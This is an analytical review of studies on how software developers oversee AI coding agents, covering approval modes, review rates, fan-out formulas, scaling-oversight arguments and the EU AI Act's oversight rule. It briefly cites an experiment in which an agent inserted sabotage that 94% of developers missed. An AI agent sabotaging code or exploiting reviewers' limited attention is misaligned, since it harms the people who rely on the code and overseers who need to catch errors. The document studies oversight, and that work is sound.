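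The new default also makes it harder to interpret the answers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, which asked how often developers approve actions without close review. The survey ran for five weeks in August and September 2026, so most or all of it took place after the first Claude Code users had moved to auto mode. A respondent who said she often approved commands without close review might have meant that she clicked "yes" without reading or that auto mode approved them for her. Respondents used various tools, so this ambiguity probably affects only some of the answers.

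### Will developers stay in control?

Huang and colleagues accept that agents have improved since their fieldwork and may now suit different tasks, handle context better and need less line-by-line review. But they expect their core findings to persist, namely that the quality of production software matters and that it requires human supervision and clear communication with the agent.

Evidence from 2026 is mostly consistent with earlier findings. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* still planned and reviewed, and the Reddit threads from that summer contain hundreds of passages about reviewing. Respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* still stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

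Users seem to have kept more control over the design than over the details. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change. Huang and colleagues had reported that developers controlled both. The results are compatible, because a developer can let the agent choose the files and then read every change, and because Anthropic's users include many people who don't develop software for a living.

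*From Delegation to Action Approval* found that the autonomy people gave agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Huang and colleagues emphasised the task, reporting that agents suited simple work but not complex work. Both may be right, since a developer can be cautious in general and more so about complex tasks. But if differences between developers matter most, the arrival of millions of new users could change overall patterns of use faster than better models do.

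*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every goal of code review faster than people and on a larger scale. It still keeps a role for people in architecture decisions with lasting consequences, security-critical parts of regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements nobody has given the agent. It therefore disagrees with Huang and colleagues mainly about routine changes, where Huang and colleagues also expect less line-by-line reading.

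Their prediction is hard to test because it is about whether production software *requires* supervision. The 2026 evidence shows that developers still supervise agents, but not that the software would be worse if they stopped. To find out, researchers could compare serious defects in similar projects with and without human review, and repeat the comparison as models improve. The prediction would fail if the projects without review were just as reliable.

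### What a finding depends on

The political scientist Kevin Munger uses the term "temporal validity" for whether a finding from one time holds at another. He treats it as part of external validity, which concerns whether results apply outside the setting of the study. Anyone who uses interviews from 2025 to describe developers in 2027 therefore has to argue that the differences between the two don't matter, much as they would if they used a study of one country to describe another.

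For coding agents, that argument depends on what produces the behaviour. The table gives rough judgments about how long four kinds of finding should last.

| The finding depends on | Example | What could change it | Likely lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interface | Developers approve commands one at a time | A new default setting | Months |
| The model's reliability | Developers give agents small pieces of work | Better models | Months to a few years |
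| Accountability at work | A developer reads every line because colleagues rely on her to know it | New company rules, contracts or laws | Probably years |
| Human attention | People read other people's code more slowly than their own | Very little | Decades |

Findings about reliability were already going out of date in 2025. One survey respondent told Huang and colleagues that only a few months earlier, people had needed to break work into quite small tasks to get good results. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that an agent "starts doing random things" after 30 minutes or an hour. A year later, Anthropic was promoting models that users could leave running for hours. Companies have an interest in making such claims, but the growth in task length is consistent with them.

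Some of these findings should last longer than others. Respondents considered agents unsuitable for work that requires knowledge of the business. A more capable model would still lack facts such as which discounts a company promised its oldest customers, unless someone supplied them. But the company could solve that problem with existing models by giving agents access to its emails and meeting notes.

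The argument that limits on attention will last rests partly on research older than coding agents. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, cite a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris in which people who had relied on an automated decision aid were slower to take over when it failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to people watching the problem instead of working on it. A new model doesn't make people more vigilant, but the amount of vigilance oversight requires may change. If agents make fewer mistakes, there is less to catch, although reviewers may also become less alert to the mistakes that remain. The three main studies don't show which effect is stronger, because none of them measured how many errors participants missed.

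Accountability also seems likely to remain a reason for reviewing code as tools change. One respondent reviewed everything himself because, as he told Huang and colleagues, "I am responsible for all code and deliverables". This will remain a good reason as long as his employer and customers blame him for failures. The evidence is thin, though, because it is mostly developers' explanations of their own behaviour. A stronger study would follow a company that stopped requiring human review and record which developers continued to review code.

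Many findings have more than one cause. If a developer reads every change both because agents make mistakes and because her manager expects it, better models would remove only the first reason. She might keep reading every change for years, or she might start to skim and still tell her manager that she had reviewed the code.

### Asking the same people twice

Two surveys a year apart can give different results because people have changed or because different people answered. Researchers can distinguish these causes by questioning the same participants more than once. Vella and Blincoe did this with professional software engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. Their participants mostly used GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, so the study largely covers the period before coding agents became common.

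Comparing each person's first and second answers showed changes that the averages hid. Participants rated whether AI made them spend less or more time reviewing code, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose only from 2.93 to 3.16, which could be chance, but 40% of individuals gave a higher rating the second time and 23% gave a lower one. Some of these changes are probably noise, since people may answer the same question differently on a different day.

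Opinions about productivity hardly changed, with 84% reporting an improvement in both waves. But the share who said AI had worsened at least one of mental effort, feedback and concentration rose from 14% to 27%. An interviewer who asked only about productivity would have missed this increase.

The study also offers some evidence that broad findings can outlast particular tools. Between the waves, 82% of the matched participants changed the combination of tools they used, but the same themes appeared in the written answers both times, including the effort of supervising AI and checking its output. But six months is a short gap, and themes this broad could persist even if people's daily work changed a lot.

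Dropout is the main weakness of repeated waves. Of the 158 eligible participants in the first wave, 95 completed the second. Those who left didn't differ significantly from those who stayed in gender, experience, role, programming language, company size or country. But Vella and Blincoe acknowledge that engineers who had become disillusioned with AI may have been less likely to answer another questionnaire about it. Of those who completed the second wave, 27% reported a worsened experience. Among all 158, the share could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the dropouts' experience had worsened, to 56%, if all of theirs had.

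Two waves also can't show why people changed. Between the waves, participants switched tools, the tools improved, and everyone gained six months of practice. Employers' policies may have changed too, but the questionnaires didn't cover them. The design also makes the data older by the time anyone reads them. Vella and Blincoe published in May 2026, 13 months after the second wave and 19 months after the first.

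A better design for studies of coding agent users would keep some participants from each wave and add new ones. Returning participants would show how individuals change, and new ones would keep the sample close to current users. Researchers could also record each person's model and permission settings, and publish each wave without waiting for the next. The questions would have to stay the same, which is hard when the tools change. Stack Overflow's annual survey asked about "AI tools" until 2025 and "AI tools or AI agents" in 2026, so the new wording may account for part of any change between those years.

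### Old studies as a baseline

Huang and colleagues put the year 2025 in their title and offer the study as a reference point for later comparisons, and Dhanorkar and colleagues call their findings a baseline. This is a good defence of both studies, because nobody can go back and watch developers supervise the agents of summer 2025. A researcher who asked developers about that period in 2027 would get two-year-old memories, and people's recollections of even last month's work are unreliable.

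A baseline is most useful if someone else can repeat the measurement. Huang and colleagues published their study materials and counted the steps agents carried out per prompt, so another team could observe 13 developers using newer models and compare the result with the original median of 1.8. By contrast, Dhanorkar and colleagues report that their interviewees "rarely" monitored agents in real time. If developers in 2027 say they "sometimes" do, researchers won't know whether monitoring has increased or people are just using a different word.

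People who cite a finding also need to include its date. If they shorten "In mid-2025, 17 experienced developers said they rarely watched their agents work" to "Developers rarely watch their agents work", they turn a statement that will still be true in 2030 into one that may already be wrong.

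## How much weight can the studies bear in arguments about scaling oversight?

Some writers cite studies of developers to argue that human oversight is keeping up with AI agents, and others cite them to argue that it will fail. Both conclusions concern quantities that interviewers rarely ask about and participants mostly couldn't provide.

### What a scaling claim has to specify

To stop an agent's error, a person has to look at the part of the work that contains it, notice it, and act before it does harm. If errors occur evenly throughout the work, the share of errors she stops is:

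share of the work examined × chance of noticing an error there × chance of acting in time

Suppose the developer with the online shop examines half of what her agent does, notices 60% of the errors in that half, and can fix 90% of those before they cause damage. She stops 27% of all errors (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9). If the agent makes 20 errors a week, about 15 get through.

Now suppose she gives agents twice as much work but has no more time to check it. She examines only a quarter of it, so the share of errors she stops falls to 13.5%. The agents make 40 errors a week, and about 35 get through. Better models could bring that number back to where it was, but they would need to make 58% fewer errors in the same amount of work.

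"Oversight scales" can mean that people keep catching the same share of errors, or that the number of errors that get through doesn't rise. If agents improve fast enough, the second can be true even while people catch a shrinking share. Anyone making either claim has to specify how the share of work people examine, their chance of noticing an error and the time they have to act change as runs get longer and the number of agents grows.

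Reading speed limits how much of an agent's code a person can review. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, someone who did nothing but read could cover 10% to 29% of one agent's output, or 3% to 10% of the output of three. Even conscientious people must therefore choose what to read when they supervise several busy agents.

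### How many agents can one person run?

Researchers who study robot operators have a simple formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it. She then has to attend to it before she can ignore it again. They call the number of robots she can operate at once the fan-out:

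fan-out = (neglect time + attention time) ÷ attention time = neglect time ÷ attention time + 1

For a coding agent, neglect time is roughly how long it runs before it needs a person. If each agent runs for 15 minutes and its work takes 5 minutes to review, one developer can keep four agents in use, because three run while she reviews the work of the fourth. The table shows how this invented example changes if runs last an hour.

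| Running time | Review time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 |
| 60 minutes | 8 minutes | 8.5 |
| 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 4 |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 |

If review always takes a third as long as the run, one person can supervise four agents however long the runs become. Longer runs let one person supervise more agents only if the attention each run needs grows more slowly than the run itself. Planning also takes attention, so a developer who spends 12 minutes on a plan and 8 on review is back to four agents. The careful planning that all three main studies describe therefore has a benefit, but it also reduces the number of agents one person can supervise.

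The formula also overestimates fan-out, because attention time tends to rise with the number of machines. Operators need time to work out which robot to attend to next and to remember what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich call the second task context acquisition, and think it probably does most to limit fan-out, regardless of what the robots can do. If each additional agent added one minute to every review, the 8.5 agents in the table would fall to about 5.7.

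Olsen and Wood (2004) found in *Fan-out* that measuring neglect time in advance, by timing how long simulated robots could keep going unaided, gave figures that were too high. Real users stepped in sooner because they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it with a distant goal. Inferring neglect time from METR's time horizons risks a similar mistake. As Anthropic points out, time horizons measure how hard a task is, not how long the model runs, and neither is a measure of how long a developer can sensibly ignore the agent.

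Engineers still use fan-out, the number of machines a person can keep busy, to plan experiments. *FleetScape* (2026) used it to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for a study of pilots. But fan-out doesn't account for the errors a person misses. A developer who cuts her review from 20 minutes to 8 by skimming more than doubles her fan-out, even if she now misses most of the mistakes. Olsen and Goodrich describe a related problem, in which a robot moves quickly toward its target but is heading into a dead end. Similarly, a coding agent can look productive because it passes every test, even if its program is badly designed.

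### Nobody has timed how review grows

The number of agents one person can oversee at once, or fan-out, depends on how checking time changes with the length of a run, which no study of coding agent users described here has measured. METR recorded how much time developers spent checking, as did Qiao and colleagues, but neither compared short runs with long ones. Dhanorkar and colleagues learned why review is laborious, but not how long it takes.

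Long and colleagues came closest by studying developers who run several agents at once. They first interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft, eight of whom typically ran three sessions. If three were the most they could manage, the formula would imply that each agent needed a minute of attention for every two minutes it ran. The researchers then built a tool that helps developers plan parallel work, logs each session and shows which agents need attention. They tested it on 16 developers, who spent 20 minutes on each of two small projects, working with and without the tool.

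With the tool, participants completed 63% more tasks per minute, and the average peak number of agents they ran at once rose from 2.31 to 3.25. They didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents, though a study of 16 people could have missed a modest improvement. More importantly for fan-out, the researchers left code review out of the tasks to focus on coordination, so participants ran the extra agent without having to check its output.

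The interviews in the same study suggest another limit, which is how many jobs can be done separately. A person may have enough attention for eight agents but only three jobs separate enough to hand out. Eleven of the 14 developers divided up code and tasks so that agents wouldn't interfere with each other, and one found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the jobs one after another. Olsen and Goodrich call the equivalent limit in robotics "task saturation".

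Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. One needed people to review 39.2% of its work to reach 76% reliability, while the other needed 29.6%.

Researchers could measure the missing relationship between run length and review by giving developers the results of runs that lasted 15 minutes, one hour and four hours, with known errors in each. They would record how long developers spent reviewing and which errors they found. They would need both measurements, since review time could stay flat because a good summary helped developers find errors quickly or because they gave up reading.

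### "Professionals keep control, so oversight is holding"

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) states the premise of this argument when it says that field observations "confirm that effective use of agents is highly controlled in practice". It draws the more cautious conclusion that developers need better ways to adjust how often an agent consults them. In its survey of 21 engineers, 13 worried about subtle bugs that get past review, so people can direct an agent closely and still doubt that they catch its mistakes.

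A good case for the full argument would combine the observations with records of what happens to agents' code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined accepted pull requests on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of those written by agents had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. If professionals direct the agents' work, and their colleagues now review it as often as they review human-written code, oversight seems to be keeping pace.

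Qualitative studies support only the first premise. Experienced developers can work in a controlled way, as Huang and colleagues observed in 13 of them. Calling this work "effective" goes beyond the evidence, because nobody compared these developers' results with those of developers who exercised less control. Huang and colleagues call for research into how these practices affect success with agents.

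The records have problems too. Agarwal and colleagues report that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were reviewed only by the developer who had run the agent, compared with 21.5% of people's. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. They also cite a study that found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time.

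Even a stable review rate would show only how much of the work people look at. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted. The test was artificial, but it shows how little a high review rate guarantees. Concluding that oversight remains effective requires evidence about the errors reviewers catch, which interviews and observations of this kind don't provide.

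### "Experts already take shortcuts, so oversight will fail"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the most developed case for pessimism about agent oversight. They cite the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues as evidence that experienced developers treat plans and passing tests as substitutes for reading the code. They accept that shortcuts are practical, but argue that human limits and powerful agents "point to a future of agent oversight driven by suboptimal control". Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so this paper is not an independent assessment of the interviews.

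The argument relies largely on a paradox that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the skills and follows the situation, so she is less prepared when she has to take over. If this applies to coding agents, developers who take shortcuts would miss errors now and become worse at finding them later, when there is more code to check.

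Interviews support the claim that skilled people take shortcuts because thorough checking takes too long. They give much weaker support to the later steps of the argument. Participants described their work only once, so researchers couldn't see whether the shortcuts grew with the volume of code or whether anybody's skills declined. Nobody checked how many errors the shortcuts let through, either. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experienced developer working in a new programming language as an example of overreliance, but the man in the interviews who fits this description read every line, and nobody tested whether his trust was misplaced.

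A shortcut can also improve oversight. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, ten of which contain an error, and a developer has time to read 20 changes carefully enough to notice any error in them. If she picks the 20 at random, she will find two errors on average. If she picks the 20 that touch payments and customer data, and eight of the errors are there, she will find eight. If she hurries through all 100 with a 30% chance of noticing each error, she will find three on average. So the value of a shortcut depends on how well it directs her attention to the errors. Interviewers can find out which signals developers use, and an experiment could then test whether those signals predict errors.

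One interviewee told Dhanorkar and colleagues that watching and criticising every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast", so he shifted his effort to writing detailed specifications for the agent to follow. His account is evidence against step-by-step oversight at high speed, but it doesn't show whether detailed specifications work.

Pessimists can reasonably reply that failure may be hard to see. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can review, and warns that it may exist long before anything visibly breaks. A lack of disasters is therefore weak evidence that the shortcuts are safe. But for the same reason, interviews can't show that oversight has already failed.

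Mitchell and colleagues criticise how companies currently build and deploy agents, but they don't consider failure inevitable. They recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotation of overseers and practice that preserves people's skills. Agarwal and colleagues also leave the outcome open. In the theory they built from blog posts and Reddit discussions, agents' effect on software depends on reviewers' expertise and how a team organises its reviews. Practitioners' opinions can't prove this, but they suggest which differences between teams researchers should examine before predicting the same result for every team.

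### "People move from approving to monitoring, so oversight scales"

The optimistic argument about scaling oversight comes from logs. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* calls this "a deliberate shift in oversight strategy". Approving actions takes some attention every time, whereas stepping in takes attention only when something goes wrong, so a person who only steps in could supervise a growing amount of work if agents make fewer mistakes per action as they improve. The agent can also help by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

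The weak point in oversight is that somebody has to notice when something goes wrong. Suppose a developer looks at each of her agents in turn for ten seconds. She returns to each one every 30 seconds if she has three agents, and every two minutes if she has 12. If a bad command becomes visible 45 seconds before it does damage, she will always look in time with three agents, but a little under half the time with 12. She could therefore fail to stop most of the harm even though her attention hasn't declined, especially if she doesn't recognise every bad command she sees.

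Interviews are useful here because they show how monitoring fails. Ten of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed arranged their screens to see every session at a glance, but the signals they missed most consistently were errors and requests for clarification, which needed an immediate response. Some found that an agent had been waiting for an answer. This mostly wastes time. An agent that continues on a wrong assumption is harder to spot because its window looks just like that of an agent doing well.

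Those accounts refute the idea that people automatically become good monitors when they stop approving actions, but they don't establish how often monitoring fails. The logs can't establish this either, because they compare newer users with experienced ones, and a claim about scaling requires comparing people who supervise a little work with people who supervise a lot. People who grant more autonomy also don't seem to make up for it elsewhere. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, they reported approving actions without close review more often.

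Software could direct a developer's limited attention to an agent's riskiest actions. Hedwig, an agent built by Shukla and colleagues, learns when to consult a developer from her past approvals and refusals. In a test that simulated a cautious developer's decisions, it asked about all four changes that an AI judge rated important, while Claude Code with written rules asked about two. Hedwig also asked about two changes that the judge rated unimportant. But if a developer approves requests out of habit, such a tool may learn to consult her less, so it matters whether approvals reflect judgment.

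### "Early adopters show what everyone will do"

Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users partly because such people can "signal emergent practices" and help identify good ones. This is a sensible way to look for practices that don't yet exist elsewhere. The first users to run five agents at once may have problems that others will face later.

A prediction that other people will adopt an early adopter's habit assumes that they will have similar tools, budgets and work, and a reason to adopt it. Interviews with early adopters can show what the habit requires, but researchers would have to study later users to find out whether it spreads.

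Long and colleagues recruited two groups that can be roughly compared. The 14 interviewees were experienced at running agents in parallel and estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time doing so. All but one of the 16 people in the later experiment rated themselves as beginners or somewhat experienced. Without the new tool, they ran 2.31 agents at their busiest, compared with the three that most interviewees considered typical. Yet 14 of the 16 already found switching between sessions mentally taxing, and 11 had missed changes in an agent's status. The newcomers shared the experienced group's difficulties before they had adopted all of its habits. Both groups came from one company, and the experiment used assigned tasks, so this is only a hint that difficulties are easier to forecast than practices.

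Early adopters' habits may also disappear because companies build them into products. The interviewees kept logs in text files because their agents' sessions were hard to follow. Someone who starts next year may never learn this habit because her tool keeps the logs for her, but she will still have to decide whether to trust them.

### From 40 minutes to a day

The observation sessions lasted 40 or 45 minutes, and Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees' small tasks made monitoring optional and review easier. An eight-hour run is far outside what these studies covered, and estimating its review time by scaling up from a short run would be a guess.

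Errors accumulate over long runs. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a run of ten steps has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and a run of 200 has about an 87% chance. To keep the risk for 200 steps at 10%, the error rate per step would have to fall to about 0.05%. Better agents may achieve this, but errors in long runs are often connected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes how an agent keeps a wrong result and builds on it. A developer who checks after ten steps may need to correct one file, but if she checks after 200, she may find a mistake in the third step that all the later work depends on.

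Long runs may also make careful reading harder. In the observations by Huang and colleagues, the participants who reviewed every change were working within their own expertise. As agents write more of a project, even its owner may stop knowing it well. Twelve of the 21 engineers surveyed by Shukla and colleagues feared losing their understanding of their own code. One person interviewed by Long and colleagues already kept track of agents by reading their notes, and said, "I'm not looking at code." If careful reading depends on knowing the code, and knowing the code depends on writing it, developers who review carefully now could lose the familiarity they need to keep doing so. The qualitative studies make this hypothesis plausible, but only a study that followed the same developers for years could test it.

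### From code to other work

An agent's work is unusually easy to check in software. Developers can read a diff, which makes the work easier to examine, and run tests, which make some errors easier to notice. They can also usually restore the old version, which gives them longer to act. Each of these raises one of the terms in the formula for stopping errors.

If an agent answered customers' complaints for the online shop, people could not test whether a reply was fair, or take back an email once a customer had read it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that emergency stops and rollbacks may not help once an agent has done something irreversible. In such work, people would have to catch errors before the agent acted, so the habit developers described most, reviewing afterwards, would work poorly.

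Some other work could be easier to oversee than programming. A bookkeeper can check in seconds whether two totals match, and a manager can read a one-page schedule in full. The claim that everyone else will find oversight at least as hard as software engineers do is therefore reasonable for jobs without tests or an undo button, but not for every job.

Evidence from elsewhere is still limited. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* bases its headline conclusion on Anthropic's early-2026 data. A study of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 fields, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Because people were closely involved in most of these systems, the study can't show what would happen if runs grew much longer.

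### What the studies can tell people who apply Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act expects overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, guard against automation bias (accepting a machine's output too readily), interpret the system's output, and override or reverse that output. The requirement won't cover most coding sessions, but organisations that must comply with it have little evidence from their own fields, so studies of developers are an obvious place to look.

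| What an overseer must be able to do | What studies of developers offer | What an organisation still has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system and spot anomalies | One developer used an agent that another team had set up, and didn't think his own team chose the model | Whether overseers notice anomalies planted in their usual work |
| Resist automation bias | Some developers trusted agents because they couldn't judge the result | How often overseers accept output that is wrong |
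| Interpret what the system produces | Developers found code they hadn't written hard to follow | Whether overseers can explain a particular result |
| Override or reverse it | Two developers found it unreliable to correct an agent during a run | How long a correction takes and what nobody can undo |

The middle column is enough to challenge an organisation that thinks naming a reviewer fulfils its duty. The developer who read every line in a language he couldn't judge is a counterexample. If a company puts a reviewer in his position, her signing off every result doesn't show that she can detect anomalies.

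A regulator can't use the studies to decide how many agents one person may supervise. A limit of four, for instance, would be too lenient if each review took half an hour and needlessly strict if it took two minutes. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the legal duty to conflict with developers' time-saving shortcuts. Their interviews can't show which shortcuts a regulator should forbid, because that depends on how many errors each one lets through.

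Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic opposes rules that prescribe particular interactions, such as human approval of every action. The company has a commercial interest in this. Still, the evidence that people approve dangerous commands without noticing them is a good reason not to treat an approval as proof of oversight, though it doesn't show that monitoring would work better. An organisation could require whichever method it prefers, test it by planting harmless errors in the overseer's normal workload, and repeat the test whenever the overseer is given more agents or longer runs.
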